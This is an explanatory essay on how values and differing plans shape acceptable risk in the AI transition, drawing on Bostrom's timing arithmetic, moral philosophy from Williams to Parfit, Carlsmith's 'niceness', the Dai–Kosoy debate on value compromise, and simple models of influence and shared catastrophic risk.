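# How much other people's plans for the AI transition should matter to you, and how values set caution

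## What it means for a plan to matter

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence systems match and then exceed humans at most work and most decisions. People who expect it disagree about how it should go. Some want to build the most capable systems quickly, some want to wait for decades, and many want something in between. They differ in their forecasts and in their values, meaning how much weight they give to people now alive, people who might live later, themselves and their families, or the total well-being in the world.

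People who accept the same forecast can still disagree about how much risk to take. The forum post *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* gives an example in which switching on a superintelligent system today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, while waiting seventy years for safety research to mature lowers the chance to 1%. A system that works as hoped will cure disease and ageing. A 55-year-old deciding for himself has perhaps 15 to 50 years left without it, so from a selfish point of view, switching it on today might make sense. From an altruistic point of view, the post calls that choice abhorrent because it risks an enormous number of future lives for the gains of one generation. A reader replied that selfishness was the wrong label, and that the divide is between people who give great weight to the distant future and people who don't.

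Both researchers care about people other than themselves. The present-focused researcher wants to launch soon because she cares about everyone now alive, strangers included. The long-future researcher cares about total welfare over all the centuries to come, so he wants to wait the seventy years.

A plan is an actor's intended course for the AI transition: what it will build, when, under what safeguards, and for whose benefit. An actor is a person, company or government whose plan can affect the outcome, such as the head of a leading laboratory or a government that controls chip exports. Few actors have a plan this complete. *Introducing Plan A*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, argues that most proposals amount to regulating a little more or a little less, and that nobody can steer the transition without some idea of what a good outcome would be.

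How far should each researcher attend to the other's plan? That depends on the answers to three questions.

- Should someone who gives heavy weight to total welfare still treat other people's plans as mattering?
- Can one actor's plan matter more than everyone else's combined?
- How much caution do different values justify, given the same forecast?

### Morally, causally and as evidence

A plan matters morally when its success is part of the good of the person who holds it. Suppose the present-focused researcher has spent twenty years trying to cure the diseases of her own generation. On many accounts of well-being, her life goes worse if that project fails, even if she never learns of the failure, and anyone who cares about her welfare has some reason to want it to succeed. On accounts that count only experience, the project matters only to the extent that she feels its success or failure.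 The AI alignment researchers Wei Dai and Vanessa Kosoy, among others, disagree about how much other people's plans should count beside one's own. Joe Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips) says that ethics also covers how one relates to agents with different values, beyond what one does for them with spare resources.

A plan matters causally when it changes what happens. If the present-focused researcher runs a leading laboratory, her colleague can't have his seventy-year wait unless she agrees to it or someone stops her. One plan can also change how useful another is. The forum post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* contrasts trying to stop the race to superintelligence through international coordination (Plan 1) with trying to make the transition go well while the race continues (Plan 2). It claims that far more money goes into Plan 2, and concludes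 that even people who place more hope in Plan 2 would do more good by putting extra effort into Plan 1. A commenter objected that the plans compete, because someone who isn't trying to stop the race has a motive to run faster. On either view, judging the value of a contribution to one plan requires knowing what is going into the other.

Another person's plan matters as evidence when it shows that your own may be mistaken. If a careful colleague has the same information and chooses differently, she may have noticed something you missed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, released in 2024, describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed sharply about the danger. The organisers looked for future events that would most change the participants' minds. One highly informative event for both camps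 was a change of mind among their peers.

How much a plan matters in one of these senses doesn't settle how much it matters in the others. If the present-focused researcher had no laboratory, money or audience, her plan would have almost no causal importance, but its success might be just as much a part of her own good, and her reasons for it might be just as instructive. If she ran a leading laboratory, her decisions could determine what happens to billions of people, but her own welfare would still count as one person's.

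The two researchers already share a forecast, so her choice to launch soon gives him no evidence about the danger of AI. It might give him evidence about ethics, if there is a truth about how much future people count and she has thought about it as hard as he has. If values are closer to tastes, her choice gives him no reason to doubt his own, though he may still have to bargain with her.

### Who counts, and for how much

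Aggregate welfare is the sum of well-being over everyone who counts, with no extra weight for anyone. Measured this way, a treatment that gives three strangers ten good years each is better than one that gives your sister twenty. The definition doesn't specify who counts. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a consistent utilitarian who cares about the long term should include sentient artificial minds as well as human ones, because it would be arbitrary to exclude anyone for their species or physical make-up.

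The two researchers draw the boundary between people who already exist and people who might exist later. On the person-affecting view, in the narrow form used in arguments about AI timing, only effects on people who already exist count. If everyone died, that would be as bad as about eight billion deaths, and the absence of later generations would not make it worse. On the impersonal view, possible future people count as much as existing ones, so the loss would also include every life that would have followed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), notes that individual mortality is a major concern from the person-affecting perspective, and human extinction from the impersonal one. He puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day. If that rate stayed constant, more than four billion people would die during a seventy-year wait.

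A value weight is how much an actor values a given group or good, such as the actor itself, existing people or future people. The present-focused researcher gives each living person a weight of one and each possible future person a weight of zero, while her colleague gives both a weight of one. Many people hold neither view exactly. Someone might value a possible future person a tenth as much as a living one, or her own children a hundred times as much as a stranger.

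That last case brings in a different distinction, between agent-neutral reasons, which are the same for everyone, and agent-relative reasons, which refer to the person who has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains it with a phone call. Suppose you have a reason to ring a friend because the call would make her happy. If the reason is only that the call would make *someone* happy, then a call to a stranger who would enjoy it equally is just as good, and the reason is agent-neutral. If it matters that she is *your* friend, the reason is agent-relative. Thomas Nagel made this exact by writing each reason as a general rule about a person *p* and an act *A*:

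- Agent-neutral: if *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- Agent-relative: if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

The test is whether *p* appears in the "if" clause. Derek Parfit, who introduced the two terms, instead called a theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aims and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. Egoism is agent-relative even though it applies to everybody. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* puts it, I have reason to pursue my welfare and you yours. Both researchers in the opening case act on agent-neutral reasons, because "this would save people now alive" does not refer to the person acting on it. The 55-year-old who wants to save himself acts on an agent-relative reason, though he may back the same early launch as the present-focused researcher.

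An actor's share of influence is the fraction of the outcome, or of the resources that shape it, that its plan controls. If five companies owned all advanced computing power in equal amounts, and computing power alone decided how the transition went, each would have a share of one fifth.

How much a larger share is worth depends on the actor's values. Value is linear if it doubles when resources double. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible has roughly linear values, since twice the resources can support twice the lives. Someone who wants a long and comfortable life for her family does not, because a second billion dollars would add far less to it than the first. These differences allow moral trade, in which each party gives up something it values less for something it values more. For example, the long-future researcher might support much faster work on narrow medical AI in return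 for his colleague's support for a long delay on the most dangerous general systems.

### Expected value and acceptable risk

The researchers' opposite choices come out of the same piece of arithmetic. To find the expected value of a gamble, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. For the present-focused researcher, take years of life as the measure of value and borrow two figures from Bostrom. The average living person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, if medicine held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A launch today, with its 50% risk, then gives the average person

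0.5 × 1,400 + 0.5 × 0 = 700 years.

Waiting gives much less, because most people now alive would die before the launch. Even if a fifth of them lived to see it, the average would be roughly 320 years.

The long-future researcher measures outcomes by *V*, the value of everything that could happen if humanity survives, rather than by years of life. A launch today is worth 0.5*V* and a launch in seventy years is worth 0.99*V*, ignoring other disasters that might strike in the meantime. The seventy-year delay itself loses very little value because the future might last for millions of years.

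Acceptable risk is the highest probability of catastrophe at which an actor would still go ahead. It depends on the alternative as well as on the actor's values. If the only alternative to launching immediately were never to launch, the limit for existing people would be about 97% on Bostrom's figures, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives them about the same life expectancy as the 40 years they have left anyway. Optimal-timing models extend this calculation to cases where the risk falls while people wait. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept higher risks.

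Expected value is a contestable rule. It ranks an even chance of 1,400 years or immediate death above 600 years for certain, because the gamble averages 700 years. A person can understand the odds and still turn that gamble down.

### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

Two people with identical values can also differ in caution because they expect different things to happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute exercise, the "concerned" group began with a median forecast of a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The "skeptical" group, mostly forecasters with strong track records, began at 0.10%. After eight weeks, in which the typical participant put in dozens of hours of work, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Someone willing to accept a 5% risk would go ahead at 0.12% but not at 20%. Factual disagreement can therefore outlast long, informed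 debate, so a lasting disagreement does not by itself prove that the two sides have different values.

The business-school researchers Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure how much of the public argument about AI is of each kind. They used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk into individual premises, then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed. On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements (those that did not depend on another disagreement in the pair) were about causes and effects, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts and 11.1% about what is desirable. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable but reach opposite conclusions about the danger.

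These percentages describe the reasoning that guests expressed, but people often leave their values unsaid, and the models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises from context. Conclusions like LeCun's and Yampolskiy's also concern whether catastrophe is likely or avoidable, which is a separate question from how much risk to tolerate. People who agree on the likelihood can still differ on how much risk they would accept, as the two researchers do.

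A single dispute can also involve both facts and values. Matthew Barnett, who posts as MatthewJBar, concedes that his case for faster AI development depends in large part on the risk being low, which is a factual claim. Others have told him that acceleration would be wrong even at low risk, because so many future lives are at stake. He rejects that argument on grounds of value. If more than 10^23 potential future people each count fully, everyone now alive makes up less than one part in ten trillion of the total. By contrast, the loudest objection to Plan A, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is that superintelligence isn't coming any time soon. Someone who makes that objection may share all the values of Plan A's authors.

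Knowing which kind of disagreement you are in helps you choose how to address it. Koçak and colleagues observe that accumulating evidence can correct forecasts and research can narrow disputes over causes, but disputes over values call for reframing or negotiation.

### Kinds of evidence

Philosophical argument can show what a person's values commit them to, such as whether concern for total welfare leaves any room for other people's projects, but the person can still reject the premises. The arithmetic of influence, which compares one plan with all the others, requires figures for the shares of influence and the value at stake. Those figures are usually guesses, and small changes in them can reverse the ranking.

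Optimal-timing models turn a forecast and a set of value weights into a launch date or a limit on risk. They are good for showing which assumption drives a conclusion, but poor for picking an actual date. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and notes that he sets aside the impersonal analysis and other important factors.

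Models of shared decisions and competition can show when a colleague's dissent should change one's own plan, or how rivals can end up taking risks that none of them would choose alone, provided that real actors resemble those in the model. Surveys record which values people say they hold, and the history of AI developers shows what companies have done when safety conflicted with speed, but neither establishes which values are right.

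## Philosophical arguments about one's own plans and other people's

Suppose the present-focused researcher, who wants to launch a superintelligent system soon, decides to judge everything by aggregate welfare. She has spent twenty years on her plan. Does that give her any reason to prefer it to a stranger's? A simple argument says no:

1. One outcome is better than another only if it contains more total well-being, and a year of good life adds the same amount to the total whoever lives it.
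2. The only reason to favour a plan is that it leads to a better outcome.
3. A plan doesn't produce more well-being just because it is hers.

So she should back whichever plan does the most good, and she shouldn't favor a plan because it is hers. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick made the first premise famous when he wrote that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's.

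Someone who cares only about total wellbeing should still count her feelings about her own plan. She will be delighted if it succeeds and miserable if it fails, and she probably works harder on it than she would on anyone else's. But her feelings count no more than a stranger's equally strong feelings. If her delight is worth one good year of life, and a rival plan would give a thousand strangers an extra good day each, she should back the rival, because a thousand days is almost three years. Strangers' feelings about their own plans count too, so she has a reason to care about those plans, though a small one in each case.

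### Projects that make up a life

Bernard Williams attacked the second premise in "A Critique of Utilitarianism", his half of a 1973 book with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. One of his examples is George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George thinks such research is wrong, but if he refuses, a man with no scruples will take the job and push the work along faster. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. The example also applies to someone who thinks nobody should be building superintelligence, but who could join a leading AI company in place of a less careful applicant.

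Williams held that people's lives get their point from the projects and convictions they take most seriously. A utilitarian must be ready to abandon any of these whenever doing so would lead to a better overall outcome, which depends partly on what other people have decided to do. George, for example, has to give up his opposition to weapons research because another chemist is enthusiastic about it. Williams thought a person who lives like that is alienated from his own actions, since they no longer come from his convictions. This objection is separate from the fact that George would hate the work, which a utilitarian can take into account when comparing outcomes.

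Probably the best reply is Peter Railton's "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984). Railton separates what makes an act right from how a person should think while acting. Someone can love her husband and stick to her work without calculating the benefits to the world, provided she would change how she lives if it stopped being for the best overall. She will seldom need to step back and check. This answers the charge that utilitarians must be cold and calculating in daily life, but it doesn't fully answer Williams, because her commitments still depend on what is best overall, and he thought some commitments shouldn't.

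Another, blunter reply is that the victims have projects too. If George's refusal leads to deadlier weapons, the people they kill lose theirs. Williams accepted that the number of lives at stake can outweigh a person's convictions. In his other famous example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen villagers from execution by shooting a twentieth himself. Williams thought Jim probably should, but denied that this was obvious. So his argument gives George's convictions some weight of their own but doesn't establish how much, and the stakes of the AI transition are far larger than nineteen lives.

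### A limited licence to favour yourself

Samuel Scheffler did try to say how much. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) he kept the first premise, so outcomes still rank by their value from an impartial point of view, but he denied that people must always bring about the best one. His "agent-centred prerogative" lets each person give their own interests extra weight, up to a fixed multiple *M*. You may choose a worse outcome as long as

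(how much worse the outcome is overall) ÷ (what the best option would cost you) ≤ *M*.

If *M* is 10 and the best option would take one good year from your life, you may refuse it if refusing leaves the total eight years lower, but not if it leaves the total twelve years lower. Scheffler's reason for allowing this was that people naturally give their own lives far more weight than an impartial ranking would, and that a moral theory can reasonably allow for this tendency.

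The prerogative permits much less when one decision affects everyone. Suppose the head of a laboratory expects to gain 100 years of life by launching now instead of later, and the early launch adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive. If those people have an average of 40 years left, the expected loss is 320 million years of life. Leaving aside other effects, she would need an *M* of about 3.2 million for the prerogative to permit the early launch. Parents need a far smaller multiple to be permitted to buy piano lessons instead of giving the money to charity.

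Shelly Kagan's well-known 1984 objection to Scheffler's prerogative is that if I may keep $10,000 that would have saved a stranger's life, then by the same reasoning I may kill a stranger to get $10,000, since the same sum and one life are at stake in both cases. Scheffler could limit the prerogative to harms that people allow rather than cause. But he would then need to defend that distinction, and he had argued in his book that nobody had a good explanation of why causing harm should be specially forbidden. The distinction would matter for the laboratory head, because launching a system that may kill everyone is closer to causing harm than to allowing it.

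### When everyone favours their own plan

Derek Parfit argues for the opposite view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two parents who can't communicate can each give either one unit of benefit to their own child or three units to the other's child. Whatever the other parent does, each parent's own child gets more if she gives him the one unit. But if both parents do this, each child gets only one unit, when each would have got three if both had helped the other's child.

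Parfit called a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if, when everyone follows it successfully, the aims it gives each person are achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. "Look after your own child first" fails in this way, and "put your own plan first" can too. He concluded that ordinary morality, which includes special duties to one's own family and friends, needs revising in such cases so that people pursue common aims.

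An egoist can fairly reply that he never proposed his principle as a code for everyone, so it is no objection to his principle that things go badly when everyone follows it. Parfit accepted this defence for theories of individual rationality but not for moral theories, because he thought a morality should work as a collective code. The parents can also solve their problem without changing their priorities, by making an agreement and keeping it. People with different values can do the same through moral trade.

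People who share one set of agent-neutral aims can't fall into Parfit's trap, because whatever one of them achieves is a success for all. The two researchers are both impartial between themselves and strangers, but their aims differ because he counts possible future people and she doesn't. Even if each acted perfectly on impartial values, they could still end up with an outcome that both consider worse than another they could have had.

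Parfit also conceded that if everyone always acted purely out of concern for total happiness, the total would probably be lower, because much human happiness comes from strong attachments to particular people and pursuits. So even a convinced utilitarian has reason to want other people to have their own plans and care about them.

### Impartiality cuts two ways

Counting everyone equally protects people whose plans would otherwise be ignored. The head of a leading AI laboratory can't claim that her plans for the future matter more than a farmer's because she is smarter or richer, or has worked on them longer.

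Judging policies by their total benefit also leaves anyone's plans open to being overridden. Suppose a policy would take a year of good life from each of a million people and give an extra week to each of a billion others. The gain is about 19 million years and the loss is one million, so anyone who goes by the total will impose the policy, even if the million don't agree and nobody compensates them. John Rawls complained in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians don't take seriously the distinction between persons. They weigh one person's loss against another's larger gain much as a single person would weigh a bad morning against a good afternoon.

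The same reasoning has much worse implications for someone with enough power. Carlsmith points out that human bodies are an inefficient use of matter for anyone who wants as much pleasure as possible. A utilitarian who could rearrange the whole world would, at least in theory, replace everyone with "hedonium", an imaginary material that produces pleasure as efficiently as possible. A rule against killing may not prevent this. Carlsmith notes in a footnote to *Being nicer than Clippy* that some moral theories forbid killing unless the stakes are high enough, and that the amount of hedonium to be gained could soon pass any such threshold.

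### Respect for agents with other values

Carlsmith argues that we have a reason to leave other people's plans alone that doesn't depend on total value, which he calls niceness. A nice agent gives other people's preferences some weight in their own right. If a group of aliens don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, regardless of how happy they are. He also thinks certain boundaries, such as those around a person's body, home and property, deserve respect. He doesn't think we should satisfy as many preferences as possible, since that would mean serving sadists too.

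Carlsmith's main example is a group of people who love paperclips. They obey the law, are kind to their neighbours, and spend their spare money filling their garages with paperclips. Most liberals would say this is their own business, like collecting stamps or listening to noise music. Carlsmith then supposes that the group is unusually productive and gradually comes to own most of the world, entirely through honest trade. Everyone else is richer than before and secure in their rights, but most of the future's resources will go into paperclips.

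Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he insists that it differs from a case in which the paperclip lovers kill everyone and take their things. People may use force against a murderer that they may not use against a competitor, even when the competitor's success would lead to an equally barren universe. Someone who judges only by the total value of the outcome can accept this distinction only as a rule of thumb. Carlsmith also argues that the more differences in values we accept as grounds for force, the more we invite either violence or uniformity.

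One reader commented under *Being nicer than Clippy* that utilitarians can already account for all this, because people value being left to do as they like in their own homes, so a sum that counts their enjoyment also counts their freedom. This argument works for garages, where the enjoyment is large compared with the value of other uses for the metal, but it is much less convincing for galaxies. If the resources could support trillions of happy lives, the pleasure a few billion people take in having their own way will barely affect the sum. Carlsmith's principle therefore adds something to a utilitarian calculation, and it adds most when the stakes are large.

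A different critic in the same discussion asked where the boundaries lie. Tall buildings block their neighbours' sunlight, but letting everyone veto such buildings leads to too little housing. Parents may make a child eat vegetables and go to school but may not abuse her, and it is hard to explain the difference by boundaries alone, without asking what harms her. Carlsmith admits that he has no settled theory of what belongs to whom, and that respect for boundaries isn't enough for a good future, because a world where every contract is kept could still lose all its love, joy and even consciousness.

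It also isn't obvious what Carlsmith's view implies for the two researchers. A launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone affects more people than the present-focused researcher, so her colleague may resist it in ways that would be wrong if she were only collecting stamps. But if he gets governments to forbid the launch for seventy years, she can say that he is keeping a cure from people who are dying and want to take the risk. Both can appeal to boundaries. I think her appeal is weaker on Carlsmith's terms, because the people who want the gamble can't take it without imposing it on those who don't.

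### Would a private utopia for everyone be good enough?

In 2021 Wei Dai and Vanessa Kosoy argued about how good a compromise between everyone's values would be. Dai had worried in a short essay, "Morality Is Scary", that AI researchers picture people as eager to find and correct their moral mistakes. He thought this described moral philosophers and few others. He suggested that morality is a status game for most people, and that an AI that faithfully served them might produce enormous waste or suffering. Part of him was more afraid of many futures with obedient AI than of one in which a machine wiped out all life to make paperclips.

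Kosoy answered that philosophers also compete for status, but in a tribe with different rules. She said that people's real values include some concern for others, though it is spread very unequally. She then offered a lower bound on how well things could go if someone solved the problem of combining different people's values. The AI would build each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person liked. Some of these utopias would be unattractive by utilitarian standards, but she far preferred this outcome to a universe full of paperclips and suspected that most people would too.

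Dai doubted that the utopias would work, since competing for status takes up so much of people's lives. He also asked what would stop someone from simulating his enemies in order to punish them, or creating low-status people to lord it over. Kosoy replied that nobody could simulate an existing person without that person's consent. She agreed that someone could create people to lord it over and that this could be bad, but she still preferred it to extinction.

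Dai had already conceded that a utilitarian would prefer almost any such future to paperclips. He then argued that a utilitarian also cares how close the future comes to the best possible universe. His rough guess was that private utopias lie about midway between paperclips and that universe on a logarithmic scale. If the best universe were worth 10^30 units and paperclips one unit, for example, the midpoint would be 10^15, or a thousand-trillionth of the best. To someone with linear values, that is nearly as disappointing as extinction.

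Kosoy replied that she isn't a utilitarian and that hardly anyone is. A utilitarian superintelligence would probably kill her and everyone she loves to reuse their atoms. She would choose it over paperclips, but if there were a decent chance of something better she would regard the people building it as "enemy combatants". (Dai said that he wasn't proposing such a project and would be scared of one himself.) Disappointing an imaginary utilitarian bothered her about as much as disappointing an imaginary paperclip maximiser. What she wanted was a solution that met five conditions:

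- Kosoy herself finds it acceptable.
- So do the vast majority of people, at least if they think it through rationally and argue in good faith.
- So do the key stakeholders.
- It leaves as few missed opportunities as possible to make someone better off at nobody's expense.
- It stands out clearly enough for people to coordinate on it.

She used "acceptable" to mean much better than paperclips, and good enough that it wouldn't be worth starting an AI race or a war to get something better.

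Dai said he wasn't a utilitarian either, because he didn't know what his values were or should be. But he thought there was a significant chance that something close to utilitarianism was right. He therefore wanted to arrange the world so that the future wouldn't be a huge disappointment by whatever standard he came to accept after long reflection, and Kosoy's compromise didn't reassure him.

Kosoy was moderately sure of her values, and more sure that they weren't different enough from most people's to justify fighting the majority over them. She thought that if most people, herself included, turned out to be utilitarians, a fair compromise would produce a universe that utilitarians liked. Dai asked what would happen if he turned out to be a utilitarian and most people didn't, or if people would have become utilitarians in a world without AI but never did in a world with it. Kosoy thought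 this unlikely because she believed that values are largely genetic and fixed, and that moral argument mostly changes which values people pretend to have. Dai hadn't seen this theory before and asked for a fuller explanation. Kosoy said she had thought about writing one but could offer only some links and general pointers.

### How the compromise would treat people who don't exist yet

Kosoy worked out a procedure in which everyone alive bargains over what the AI will do, and if they fail to agree, everyone dies. That outcome is a reasonable starting point for the bargaining if the alternative to a successful project is an AI that kills us, and it means nobody accepts a result they consider worse than death. One objection was that if millions of people wanted something nasty to happen to someone they hated, that person could do badly in the bargaining.

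Her answer was to bargain twice. Let *u* be person *i*'s measure of how good an outcome is. It depends on *i*'s own experiences, *xᵢ*, on everybody else's experiences, *x₋ᵢ*, and on facts that nobody observes, *y*. For the first round she replaces *u* with

(*Dᵢu*)(*xᵢ*, *x₋ᵢ*, *y*) = the maximum of *u*(*xᵢ*, *x′*, *y*) over all possible *x′*.

In words, person *i* judges each outcome as though everyone else's life were going exactly as *i* would wish, so she gains nothing in this round by bargaining over how other people live. The result becomes the new fallback for a second round, in which people bargain with their real preferences and can still make any exchange that suits them all. Kosoy gave the example of a majority who are disgusted by gay sex and don't want it to happen anywhere. Kosoy would rather tolerate distant things she disapproves of than let other people control her life.

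Only people alive at the launch take part in the bargain. Future people count only as far as existing people care about them. Kosoy's reasons were that an AI can observe only people who exist, and that a project needs only their consent. A commenter asked about a case in which 90% of people want later generations to have a say and 10% will agree only if they keep their share of power permanently. Kosoy said that the 10% would keep roughly a tenth of the power forever, and that this was worth accepting to get their agreement.

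This is a large concession for the long-future researcher. He thinks possible people count as much as he does, but the bargain includes their interests only as one of his preferences, backed by one person's bargaining power. The present-focused researcher gives up far less. So a procedure designed to be fair between existing people with different values already favors one view of who counts.

### Uncertainty as a reason to keep options open

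Dai's last argument is that if you might later discover you were wrong about what matters, you have a reason not to give away or use up the resources you would need to correct the mistake. You don't have to be a utilitarian to accept this. A comment under *Being nicer than Clippy* applied the same reasoning to AI systems whose values differ from ours. We could give them part of the universe later if careful reflection showed that we should, but if we gave it to them now, we might not be able to get it back.

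Carlsmith replied that a small group of programmers could say the same about the rest of humanity. They could take control, work out their own values at leisure, and share power afterwards if that proved right. His critic saw two differences. Taking control would invite conflict, because other people wouldn't trust the programmers. The programmers would also have reason to doubt their own judgment, since individuals and small groups who try to solve morality alone tend to become overconfident or get stuck, while humanity as a whole has made some progress. I think both points are good reasons to keep power spread out, but they depend on claims about history and psychology that a group that thought itself unusually wise could dispute.

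In the essay before that one, Carlsmith describes how far the distrust can go. Some people who worry about AI believe that value is fragile, meaning that an all-powerful optimiser with slightly wrong values would produce a nearly worthless world. If this is true of any difference in values, however small, then everyone else is as dangerous as a paperclip maximiser, and so are you after a book changes your values. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks that many people would create a far better world than a paperclip maximiser would, and that how far human values would converge on reflection is an open question.

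Keeping options open has drawbacks too. The present-focused researcher can point out that people are dying in the meantime, and that death closes their options for good. The reflection may also take a very long time. In later comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai wrote that the problem seems to need a breakthrough in how to do philosophy, one convincing enough that everyone ends up agreeing with it. Uncertainty alone also doesn't determine how much to sacrifice to guard against each way of being wrong. If Dai gave utilitarianism a 10% chance and multiplied by the stakes, the enormous stakes it assigns would outweigh every other moral view, and he would act as a utilitarian despite his uncertainty.

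### Which steps are about values

Dai and Kosoy disagreed about several things at once, and some of them are open to evidence.

| Step in the argument | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Private utopias are far better than extinction | Values: Kosoy thinks so, but on Dai's rough guess a utilitarian would find them only slightly better |
| Private utopias achieve only a tiny part of what is possible | Both: how much better an optimised universe could be, and whether value is linear |
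| It matters little if utilitarians are disappointed | Values |
| People's values are mostly fixed, and similar to one another | Facts about psychology |
| People would improve their values with an AI's help | Facts about how people would use it, and values in deciding what counts as improvement |
| The key stakeholders would accept the compromise | Facts about who they are and what they want |

Much of the argument depends on the fourth step. If Kosoy is right about it, she gives up very little by compromising, and Dai's fear of ending up in a small utilitarian minority is probably misplaced. If she is wrong, some people will lose almost everything they would have cared about. One commenter was hopeful for a different reason, expecting that people with free access to a well-behaved AI would gradually move from private utopias towards something a utilitarian would prefer. Dai asked what would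 happen if those people told the AI to make them more moral, but meant that they wanted fewer doubts about what they already believed.

The two researchers can't learn from arguments of this kind how much influence they have. George's choice depends on who would take the job if he refused it. Nobody can apply Kosoy's third condition without knowing who the key stakeholders are, and Carlsmith's paperclip lovers own most of the world only because he assumed it. A person might accept that everyone's plans deserve equal respect and then find that one company's decision will settle what happens to all of them.

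## When one actor's plan outweighs all the others

How much one plan matters compared with everyone else's depends on how the plans combine. If each actor ends up controlling its own part of the future, the results add up. If any one actor can cause a disaster that kills everyone, a good plan is worth little unless the others are careful too. The simple models of these two cases use illustrative numbers, not estimates.

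### When actors divide the resources

Suppose the long-future researcher judges every outcome by his own values. For each actor he multiplies its share of influence, *s*, by the value it gets from each unit of resources, *v*, and then adds up the results:

total value = *s*₁*v*₁ + *s*₂*v*₂ + … + *sₙvₙ*

He sets the scale so that the best possible use of a unit scores 1.

The researcher controls 0.1% of all resources. Each unit of them is worth 1 to him if his plan succeeds and 0 if he wastes it, so the success of his plan is worth 0.001. Everyone else controls the other 99.9% but wants things he cares little about. He thinks each unit of their resources will be worth 0.0005 to him if their plans go well and 0.0001 if they go badly, so the success of their plans is worth 0.999 × 0.0004, or about 0.0004. By his values, his own plan matters two and a half times as much as everyone else's combined.

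His plan outweighs all the others combined because the gap between success and failure is much larger for him than for everyone else. With a 0.1% share, his plan outweighs the others only if theirs vary by less than about 0.001 per unit. If their plans could reach 0.01 instead of 0.0005, they would together matter about ten times as much as his.

Even if other people's current plans matter little to him, he would be foolish to ignore them, because changing them could matter a great deal. If he could persuade the others to give 1% of their resources to the use he thinks best, he would gain about 0.01, ten times the value of his own plan. That may be possible through moral trade.

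The figures also leave out the possibility that someone will use resources to do harm. If 0.2% of the others' resources might go towards something as bad as his plan is good, such as creating minds to torture them, preventing that would be worth 0.002, twice as much as his own plan.

The present-focused researcher can do the same calculation with her values and find that her plan outweighs everyone else's, including his. The two results don't contradict each other, because the researchers are measuring different things. But neither can use the result to convince a third person, who would have to repeat the calculation with their own values.

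### When everyone shares the risk

Now suppose that any of ten actors could cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. If their risks are independent, meaning that one actor's failure doesn't make another's more likely, then the chance that humanity survives is

(1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*₁₀)

where each *r* is one actor's risk of causing the catastrophe.

| | Ten actors at 2% each | One actor at 20%, nine at 1% |
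|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 81.7% | 73.1% |
| Gain if the first actor removes its risk | 1.7 points | 18.3 points |
| Gain if the other nine remove theirs | 16.3 points | 6.9 points |

When all ten actors are equally risky, the other nine together matter about ten times as much as any one of them. But a single reckless actor matters more than twice as much as all the others together. An actor outweighs the rest if its risk is higher than their combined risk. Nine risks of 1% combine to 8.6%, well below the reckless actor's 20%. Nine risks of 2% combine to 16.6%, so an actor would need a risk above that to outweigh them.

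Wealth isn't part of this calculation, so one small, careless laboratory can outweigh nine very large ones. People with very different values should also agree on the ranking, as long as they all want humanity to survive.

Independence is probably the weakest assumption. Suppose all ten laboratories rely on the same safety method, and there is a 20% chance that it has a flaw that would let any of their systems kill everyone. The danger stays the same if one laboratory gives up its project, or even if nine do, because the tenth is enough to cause the catastrophe. Survival becomes more likely only if all ten stop or somebody fixes the method.

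The model also assumes that when one actor stops creating a risk, nobody else recreates it. George's refusal to work on weapons only left the job to a keener chemist, and if a reckless company shuts down, its engineers and customers may move to an equally reckless rival.

### How much better the best use of resources could be

The long-future researcher's plan outweighs the others only because he thinks the best use of resources is thousands of times better than what other people will do with them. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this idea the "extremity of the best". The paper defines it as true if near-best uses are on average worth more than a thousand times as much as the other beneficial uses likely to occur. That is roughly the ratio at which the plan of someone with a thousandth of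 the resources starts to outweigh the rest.

Whether the idea holds depends on how the best uses of matter compare with the ones people are likely to choose. The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless is a bad argument for it. Forethought points out that General Motors makes cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car.

There is a little evidence on both sides, at least if good experiences are what matters. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that a few experiences far exceed the rest. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Both patterns could be real. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding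 one baby, even if holding one is vastly better than eating ice cream.

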